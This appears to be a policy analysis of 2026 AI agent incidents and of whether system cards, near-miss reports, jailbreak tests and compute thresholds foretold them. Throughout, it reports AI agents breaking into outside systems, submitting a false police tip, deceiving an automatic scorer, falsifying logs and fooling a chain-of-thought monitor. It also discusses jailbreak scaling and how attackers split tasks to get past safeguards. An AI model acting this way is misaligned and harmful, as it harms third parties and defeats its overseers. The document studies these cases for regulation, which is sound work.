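Safeguards made an even larger difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises computer systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products.

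OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves, but suppose, for illustration, that an agent attacks something off limits in 5% of runs under research settings. A hundredfold reduction in the product would bring that down to one run in 2,000. A tester who tried the product 500 times would have a 78% chance of seeing no attack at all, while staff were using a version that attacked in one run in 20. A system card with results only for the product would be accurate and reassuring, but almost no help in anticipating the July incident. Results from the stripped-down model alone would greatly exaggerate the risk to customers. A regulator therefore needs to know which settings the tester used, and preferably to see results for both.

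### Below the reporting threshold

The model that did most of the damage was an internal-only one that a small number of OpenAI staff used for research. OpenAI never planned to release it, so there was no launch for a system card to accompany. A public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for a reportable incident, though OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. If OpenAI did not have to tell California about a break-in at another company, it would not have had to report the signals of May and June either. The only regular filing where they might have appeared was the confidential summary of risk from internal use that developers submit to the state, and a developer could write one about catastrophic risk without mentioning a few stray notes between agents.

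### What Anthropic's system cards had already described

Anthropic's incidents can be compared with its system cards, which had already described similar conduct. OpenAI's technical report does not allow such a comparison. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed the conduct to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear signs that they were real.

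Anthropic had reported milder versions of both in earlier documents. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covers a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent unauthorised emails and taken risky actions without permission. Anthropic had also reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. A reader could have anticipated the kind of misbehaviour from these reports, but not its severity. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

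The rates in the cards were more reassuring than the anecdotes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, records that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which still allows up to 100 cases per million. Mythos Preview's rate of destructive behaviour was 18% to 25%, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, in a test that supplied the start of the model's response. A regulator who followed this trend would have expected the next Mythos model to be safer still.

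Mythos 5 was the worst of the models that Anthropic tested after the incidents. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did similar things in about 30%. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on separate tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. So a propensity test aimed at the right conduct can distinguish a riskier model from a safer one. But Anthropic designed these tests after seeing the failures, and it had never before tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The tests have not yet predicted an incident that was unknown when they were designed.

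The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the same model misbehaving in a different exercise. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The sample is small, but because the total number of runs is known, a regulator can estimate how often the behaviour occurs under these conditions, which would not be possible from descriptions of the nine incidents alone.

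Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on. A rule that flagged models whose misconduct increased during training would therefore have missed this fault in Mythos 5, although it would have flagged OpenAI's internal-only model. The two companies counted different kinds of conduct, and two models are far too few to estimate how often such a rule would flag a model that misbehaves, but the comparison is a reason not to rely on trends alone.

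Anthropic later ran new chain-of-thought monitors over the incidents. They caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's confidence in its improved monitors may therefore be justified for agents that reason openly about cheating, as many of the July agents did, but not necessarily for a model that convinces itself it is doing no harm.

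### A false murder tip, and how long it took to find

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a payment or an access code, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and described their impact as minimal.

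In the best-documented case, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general.

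Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it nine days after that, on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police had never noticed the tip because the website had marked it as spam. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

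Anthropic classes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Its cards had described this general behaviour in larger models. Nobody could have predicted a false witness statement from Haiku 4.5 using those cards, but a one-sentence description of the test might have been enough to raise the concern. An official who read that Anthropic was sending agents to random live websites, with permission to submit forms, would probably have asked what kinds of forms they might find.

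One of the break-ins took even longer to detect. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a group of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident in August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had occurred in January, about seven months earlier. Whatever the law required, Anthropic could not have warned anyone in time, because it did not yet know about the break-in.

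A developer's first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after experiments that varied the evidence shown to the models, Anthropic had concluded that their reasoning was biased, and it regretted taking their statements at face value. A regulator that received only the first report might have demanded better network settings without addressing the models' conduct.

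### METR's survey of four companies

METR had warned of trouble with internal agents before the July incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, the main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

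As part of this work, METR collected cases in which an agent had clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44:

| Where METR found the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards (13 for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7, 1 for Opus 4.6) | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
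| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

In 25 of the cases, the agent exceeded its limits and did something deceptive. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, and believes that most of the incidents from public documents happened in real use.

In these cases no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case. A few months later, the July agents attempted more than these cases had suggested. METR and Redwood found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI denies that any of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

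The survey identified internal agents as a danger before the most serious known case occurred, but a regulator could not have used it to predict which company would have that case, or when. METR's conclusion was about agents at AI companies in general, so it was a better reason to inspect all four companies than to stop any particular test.

### Near misses as predictors

The main statistical argument for reporting near misses is that they are much more common than disasters. Serious failures are so rare that regulators can't quickly learn from them whether a warning sign works. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a single model. When events are frequent, regulators can tell within months whether a change in training or safeguards has helped.

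Near misses can also reveal a cause that several companies share. Tasks without a permitted solution contributed to the incident at OpenAI, and Anthropic found the same weakness in its own tests. In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. If Anthropic had found that case promptly and a regulator had passed on the lesson, OpenAI could have checked its tests for similar flaws months before July. The bill before Congress and CSET's proposal for compulsory reporting could both help spread such lessons.

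Near misses help predict serious incidents only if companies with more near misses, or worse ones, go on to have serious incidents more often. Nobody has shown this for AI agents. California's abandoned disengagement reports for self-driving cars rested on the same assumption. The Hugging Face chronology is a single case, and investigators assembled it by working backwards from the failure.

The total number of agent runs is often missing too, as it is for METR's 44 incidents. Even the 18 from METR's own tests were chosen as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 cases of cheating. The list is a good guide to the kinds of things agents do, but nobody can use it to calculate a rate or tell whether the rate is rising.

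Under-reporting distorts comparisons between companies. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. A regulator who ranked companies by the number of published incidents would put Anthropic last and any company that had published nothing first. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report. If disclosure led to punishment, a company could improve its record by searching its logs less carefully.

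A rule that required companies to report everything would create the opposite problem. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. A second review, by Claude, found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Those incidents comprised seven runs that had led to break-ins, so the first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each one. No regulator could read that many reports. This ratio is a slightly unfair measure of the scan, which was designed to detect internet access and not misconduct, but any automatic trigger broad enough to catch rare events will also flag many trivial ones.

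Companies could avoid much of this by reporting near misses in two forms. One is a regular count of events that a computer can log, such as attempts to use a forbidden permission, along with the number of runs and the safeguards in place. The other is a description of the few most serious events, including those that harmed nobody. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* contains a rough example of the second form. The company searched its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited several faults in the closed environments, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. It did not report how many faults there were or how many runs could have exploited them.

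Such a count might have shown the rise in serious misconduct during the training of OpenAI's internal-only model, but it would not have shown the January break-in, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

### Who investigates

The inquiry by METR and Redwood shows what outsiders can add, and how much their work depends on the company that invites them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. This was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

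OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR and Redwood concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would help if agents were looking for solutions, but would do little to stop them from trying to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include investigating the incidents in training or checking the claims in OpenAI's technical report. The history of early warnings, the most useful part for prediction, therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, although METR states that nothing important was removed without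 an explicit note.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its investigators worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in after the next incident. This worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for an investigation of its four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. These terms could let METR check for earlier warnings, which it could not do at OpenAI, but they still depend on Anthropic's consent. An independent public body of the kind CSET proposes would not need a company's consent, but to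 find a case like the January break-in, it would also need the power to search the company's logs for incidents the company had missed.

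## Whether safeguard tests foretold later jailbreaks

Outsiders can study jailbreaks more easily than misconduct by internal agents, because anyone with an account can attack a released model. Developers also publish much about how well their safeguards resist attack, including success rates, bug-bounty results and the hours outside experts needed to break them. For the few 2026 releases with enough evidence to compare, outside testers' results gave better warning of later jailbreaks than the developers' own percentages.

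### What a success rate measures

An attack-success rate is the share of harmful requests that testers got a model to answer. It depends on which requests they chose, how many times they tried each one, and how they judged the answers. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers put the same requests to a model repeatedly. The success rate was 100% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and about 42% when the researchers read the answers themselves. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

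A rate may also cover only one layer of a product's defences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test in which simulated attackers adapt over a conversation, but OpenAI runs it without the monitoring that protects the product. The main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-5.5. On the most severe biology requests, its share of safe responses fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. But OpenAI had also added a new kind of monitor, and it estimates that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A regulator who saw only the test scores might have concluded that the new product was no harder to misuse than the old one.

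### One attempt and many

Even an accurate rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% reduces the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has a 63% chance. Software can easily make 1,000 attempts unless the developer notices and closes the account.

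Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose that one request in ten has a 9.1% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have 0.1%. The average is still 1%, so a system card could carry the same number in both cases, but success grows far more slowly:

| Attempts per request | Requests answered if all have a 1% chance | Requests answered if the chances differ |
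|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 67% |

Researchers have measured this growth on real models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack-success rate (ASR) after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The researchers used the curve to forecast the success of a large attack from a tenth of the attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the pattern to averaging over different prompts. A request with success rate $p$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. But if enough requests have rates close to zero, they keep the average from shrinking that fast, and the share of unanswered requests falls only as a power of $N$.

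The law is probably only approximate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success did not follow a clean power law. Other work had reported that growth switches to an exponential form when $N$ is large, but the paper suggests that this may be an artefact of small datasets. A regulator could use such a curve to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000, but should be much more doubtful about a forecast for a million. Developers could make this extrapolation possible by publishing success rates at several numbers of attempts instead of one.

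Human attackers also learn from their failures, which a fixed success rate doesn't account for. Their most valuable discovery is a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request without being redesigned. Once an attacker has one, the chance of success on the next request may jump from 1% to nearly 100%.

The same problem affects the figures for monitors. OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones, in test sets that it made deliberately difficult. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. If the cybersecurity monitor's misses were independent, the chance of its missing five harmful steps would be $0.194^5$, or about one in 3,600. But a universal jailbreak that gets past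 the monitor once will probably do so again. A regulator should therefore distrust the assumption of independence, which overstates both the success of an attacker who keeps retrying and the difficulty of a long attack.

### How long experts need

Measuring how much effort experts need to find a jailbreak that works reliably avoids some of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of leading models with their developers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. OpenAI's system cards contain AISI's results for two later models.

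| System | Kind of misuse | Expert effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The table doesn't show that progress stopped in 2026, because its first two results concern biology, which companies have defended most heavily, and its last two concern cyberattacks. AISI found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological requests than for others. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could also see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and how it classified each message as they worked. A real attacker would have none of this and might need far longer, though one who buys or copies a finished jailbreak needs hardly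 any time.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its trends report, so knowing only that experts broke a model is almost useless for comparing it with others. The number of hours they needed is more informative, provided that the kind of misuse and the testers' access are the same.

A model's general ability is a poor substitute for such a test. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red-teaming, gives the same explanation for the 40-fold improvement and credits investments such as separate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag harmful messages. A list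 of the safeguards on each model and the kinds of request they cover could therefore help a regulator predict where jailbreaks will be easy.

### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, had drawn about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked only for a particular task, but no universal one. The article also reports that Anthropic's own automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple.

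Amazon researchers soon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with officials on 11 June, two days after the release. The next day, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

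People who knew about the report disagreed over how serious the jailbreak was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* gives the opposing account in its headline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but other companies and officials could check its claim about weaker models.

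If Anthropic's account is right, the bug bounty was a fairly good forecast. Outsiders had found two narrow jailbreaks before release, and Amazon found another soon afterwards. The bounty had produced roughly one narrow jailbreak for every 500 hours of effort. If 1,000 users had each spent half an hour trying to break the model on its first day, they would have put in the same 500 hours. The 5.4% figure was much less useful because readers could not have used it to predict how soon somebody would find a jailbreak or what it would unlock.

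Finding no universal jailbreak in the bounty's 1,000 hours was only limited evidence that Fable 5 would resist one. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate per hour, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one every 330 hours or so. Some bounty hunters are also less skilled than AISI's staff. But 330 hours would be far longer than the six that GPT-5.5 withstood, so the bounty was a reason to expect Fable 5 to resist jailbreaking for longer.

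Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure applies only to that method, so a regulator can't assume the classifier would block a new attack as often.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

Officials had no agreed scale for judging what Amazon had found. Anthropic has since drafted one with other companies. It rates jailbreaks on five levels, from 0 to 4, based on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others can obtain them. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool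 could find the flaw, but it would score 0 now because every scanner detects it.

The number of jailbreaks can also change because the rules changed, even if the model behaves the same way. Anthropic blocked some kinds of vulnerability searching in Fable 5 that it allows in the successor model, Fable 5.1, so an answer that counted as a jailbreak in June might now be allowed. A regulator comparing two cards would need to know what each developer was trying to block, as well as how often it failed.

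### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the launch version of its cyber safeguards blocked all the verified, high-severity jailbreaks from OpenAI's outside red-team campaigns. But it also reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration error.

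The first statement covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Any developer that fixes the flaws its testers report could make the same statement. AISI's result was a better guide to later results. When OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.6 eleven weeks later, AISI had broken that model's stronger safeguards in every round.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily than any earlier model. Four private red-team organisations worked on it for over a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best of these initially let the model complete 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and 0% after OpenAI improved the defences. OpenAI also fixed the specific jailbreaks AISI found, but AISI expected further testing to uncover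 similar ones.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. If AISI had not already found this jailbreak, its forecast was correct. Either way, the fall from 10% to 0% did not show that the model had become safe from other attacks. AISI's one-sentence forecast, available on the day of release, was more useful to a regulator than the percentage.

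### Where the safeguards held

Fable 5 is the clearest example of safeguards that held against serious attack. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, although the public had been able to use the model for only about three days. Better evidence came on 29 July, four weeks after the model's return. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, and that FAR.AI found no way to jailbreak either one universally for less than about $14,000. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

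FAR.AI's and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't necessarily conflict, because AISI's testers had privileged access and a different budget. FAR.AI's result suggests that a casual criminal would probably give up on GPT-5.6 Sol and try another model, while AISI's points to a risk from skilled attackers who have time to learn how the monitor works. $14,000 is also not a large sum for an organised criminal group.

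A regulator could not have seen these differences in the developers' own percentages, because the developers tested in different ways. xAI's tests used single messages, and Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests. Anthropic's automated attackers could continue for 400 turns, and the figure for Fable 5 was 5.4%. An outside tester who puts every model through the same attacks makes the results comparable, which can help a regulator decide which developer to question first.

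The evidence is still limited. The releases come from two developers, and both fixed the jailbreaks that outsiders had reported, so some correct warnings may now look like false alarms. GPT-5.6 also had a limited release at first (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*), so the public had less opportunity to attack it. To compare models fairly, a regulator would need to know how many people had tried to break each one and for how long.

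### Open-weight models

Safeguard tests are much less useful for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. AISI reports that basic methods can cheaply remove the refusals a developer has trained into them. Users can also switch off any separate monitor. AISI's experts defeated the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, and about as quickly as those of weakly defended closed models.

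The refusal rate on an open-weight model's card measures how often the model refuses when used as supplied. It can help predict ordinary misbehaviour, such as harmful advice to a user who never tried to provoke it, but not deliberate misuse, because a determined user will remove the refusals whether the rate is 90% or 99.9%. To predict misuse, a regulator needs to know what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

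Leaving certain harmful material out of the training data is a partial exception. AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some dangerous skills while keeping its useful ones, but it remains unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. A developer that relies on it could report how much further training it took to restore the missing knowledge, which would be the closest equivalent to expert hours for a closed model.

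OpenAI and Anthropic could repair their safeguards after outsiders broke them, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so a warning about such a model helps a regulator only if it arrives before release.

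## Whether compute figures and capability tests foretold dangerous capabilities

Regulators mostly rely on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and the capability tests in the developer's system card to judge what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Compute is an early but crude signal. Capability tests are more informative, although Anthropic's record on cyberattacks suggests that the raw results were a better warning than the company's conclusions.

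### What the compute thresholds count

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts every operation in the whole of a model's training. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a measure of how fast the hardware runs, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. A common rule of thumb for the total is

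$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training text. Each weight takes part in about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line. The line in the Californian and New York laws is ten times higher, at 10^26.

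Models trained with more compute tend to have greater general ability, because a larger network can learn more patterns and more text gives it more to learn from. Dangerous skills often come with general ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not optimised the model for cyberattacks and that any such skill probably emerged from its general capabilities. If so, a measure of general ability can give some warning of a specific danger nobody trained for.

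The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute can be measured by fairly authoritative methods and that data centre operators may be able to check the result. The thresholds also exempt most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out training on this scale, and only once or twice a year.

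### Where compute misleads

The legal thresholds are fixed, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many that are no longer exceptional. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so some capable models fall below the threshold. Raising it would reduce false alarms but miss more capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

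A model can also do better by reasoning for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes obligations based on this run-time compute. It cites research on how developers could reach leading capabilities while staying below a training threshold, including by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Developers could also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Regulators might not notice these workarounds, because the rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on those figures in the three jurisdictions it examines.

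A model's measured ability can rise after training without any change to its compute figure. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, when Anthropic tested it than when the benchmark's creators did. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* attributes the higher score to better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its instructions and runs its tools) and looser limits on the length of its work.

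METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so a regulator watching only compute would have missed the acceleration.

Compute figures might be more useful for explaining a jump in capability after it happens. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, which it declined to describe. The paper suggests that a larger training run probably also contributed. A published compute figure would have helped outsiders weigh these explanations.

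*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work best as a cheap initial filter for developers that deserve a closer look. That seems right, because false alarms matter less when they only lead to some extra paperwork. But a capable model below the threshold may escape scrutiny altogether, so a regulator would need another way to catch it.

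### Cyber tests before an AI-run espionage campaign

Cyber capability is the best case for checking tests against later events, because Anthropic published several sets of test results in 2025 and then discovered a serious attack that used its models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests, and divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

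| Published in 2025 | Test result | Anthropic's conclusion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, and a Claude model solved one without assistance for the first time | Not "catastrophically risky" | Almost 4 months before detection |
| July | Claude Opus 4 was much better at multi-step attacks but struggled to keep to long plans | Significant progress, with important limitations | 2 months before |
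| August | Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 public hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4 | Incremental improvement | About 1 month before |
| Late September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved over 80% of a similar set, but captured nothing important in five simulated networks | A "critical gap" in its ability to run mostly autonomous operations | About 2 weeks after |

The May result was a warning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that the network challenges were so close to real operations that any success was significant. It also listed among its main concerns an elite group using AI to run many attacks in parallel, possibly with expert-built software. This was close to what happened in September. A regulator who read the card could have anticipated the type of attack almost four months ahead, though not who would carry it out or when.

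Higher scores alone would have been a poor warning sign, because Anthropic reported them for all three models in the table. A first success on a new kind of task is a more specific sign, but it would still have flagged both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The attackers must have used a model earlier than Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the attack. Anthropic doesn't name the model they used, so outsiders can't check whether it had shown this sign.

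Anthropic's written conclusions were less useful than its scores. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, it reported that feedback from its red-teamers suggested the model could not carry out "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Yet an older Claude model had just carried out most of a real cyberattack campaign. In *baybar's shortform*, an online discussion of the attack, baybar argues that Anthropic had underestimated a dangerous capability. Others replied that the attackers did not need advanced skills, since they used ordinary open-source tools, and that Anthropic may have known about the attack but not considered it mostly autonomous. If so, most readers of the card would have misunderstood the phrase.

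Anthropic's narrower conclusion, that its models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic attacks, may still have been correct, since the campaign was serious but not catastrophic. A regulator can learn little about espionage or fraud from a reassuring statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic declared an "inflection point" for AI's effect on cybersecurity in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), days after the Sonnet 4.5 card, and this was a much clearer warning than the card's.

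None of the test results could have automatically triggered stronger safeguards, because Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives this as the reason Anthropic ran only some of the cyber tests on Opus 4.1. The company therefore did less testing on its newest leading model just before it discovered the campaign.

### Why tests can underrate a model

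Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to draw out a model's best performance. The attackers may have got more out of Claude than Anthropic's testers did. For Opus 4, Anthropic had used a specialised attack harness, software that helps a model plan and carry out an attack on a simulated network. It replaced the harness with an ordinary command line for Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become more capable. The attackers built a framework that divided up the work, ran several Claude agents at once and tracked their progress. Sonnet 4.5's failure on the five simulated networks was therefore weak evidence about what it could do for an attacker with such a framework.

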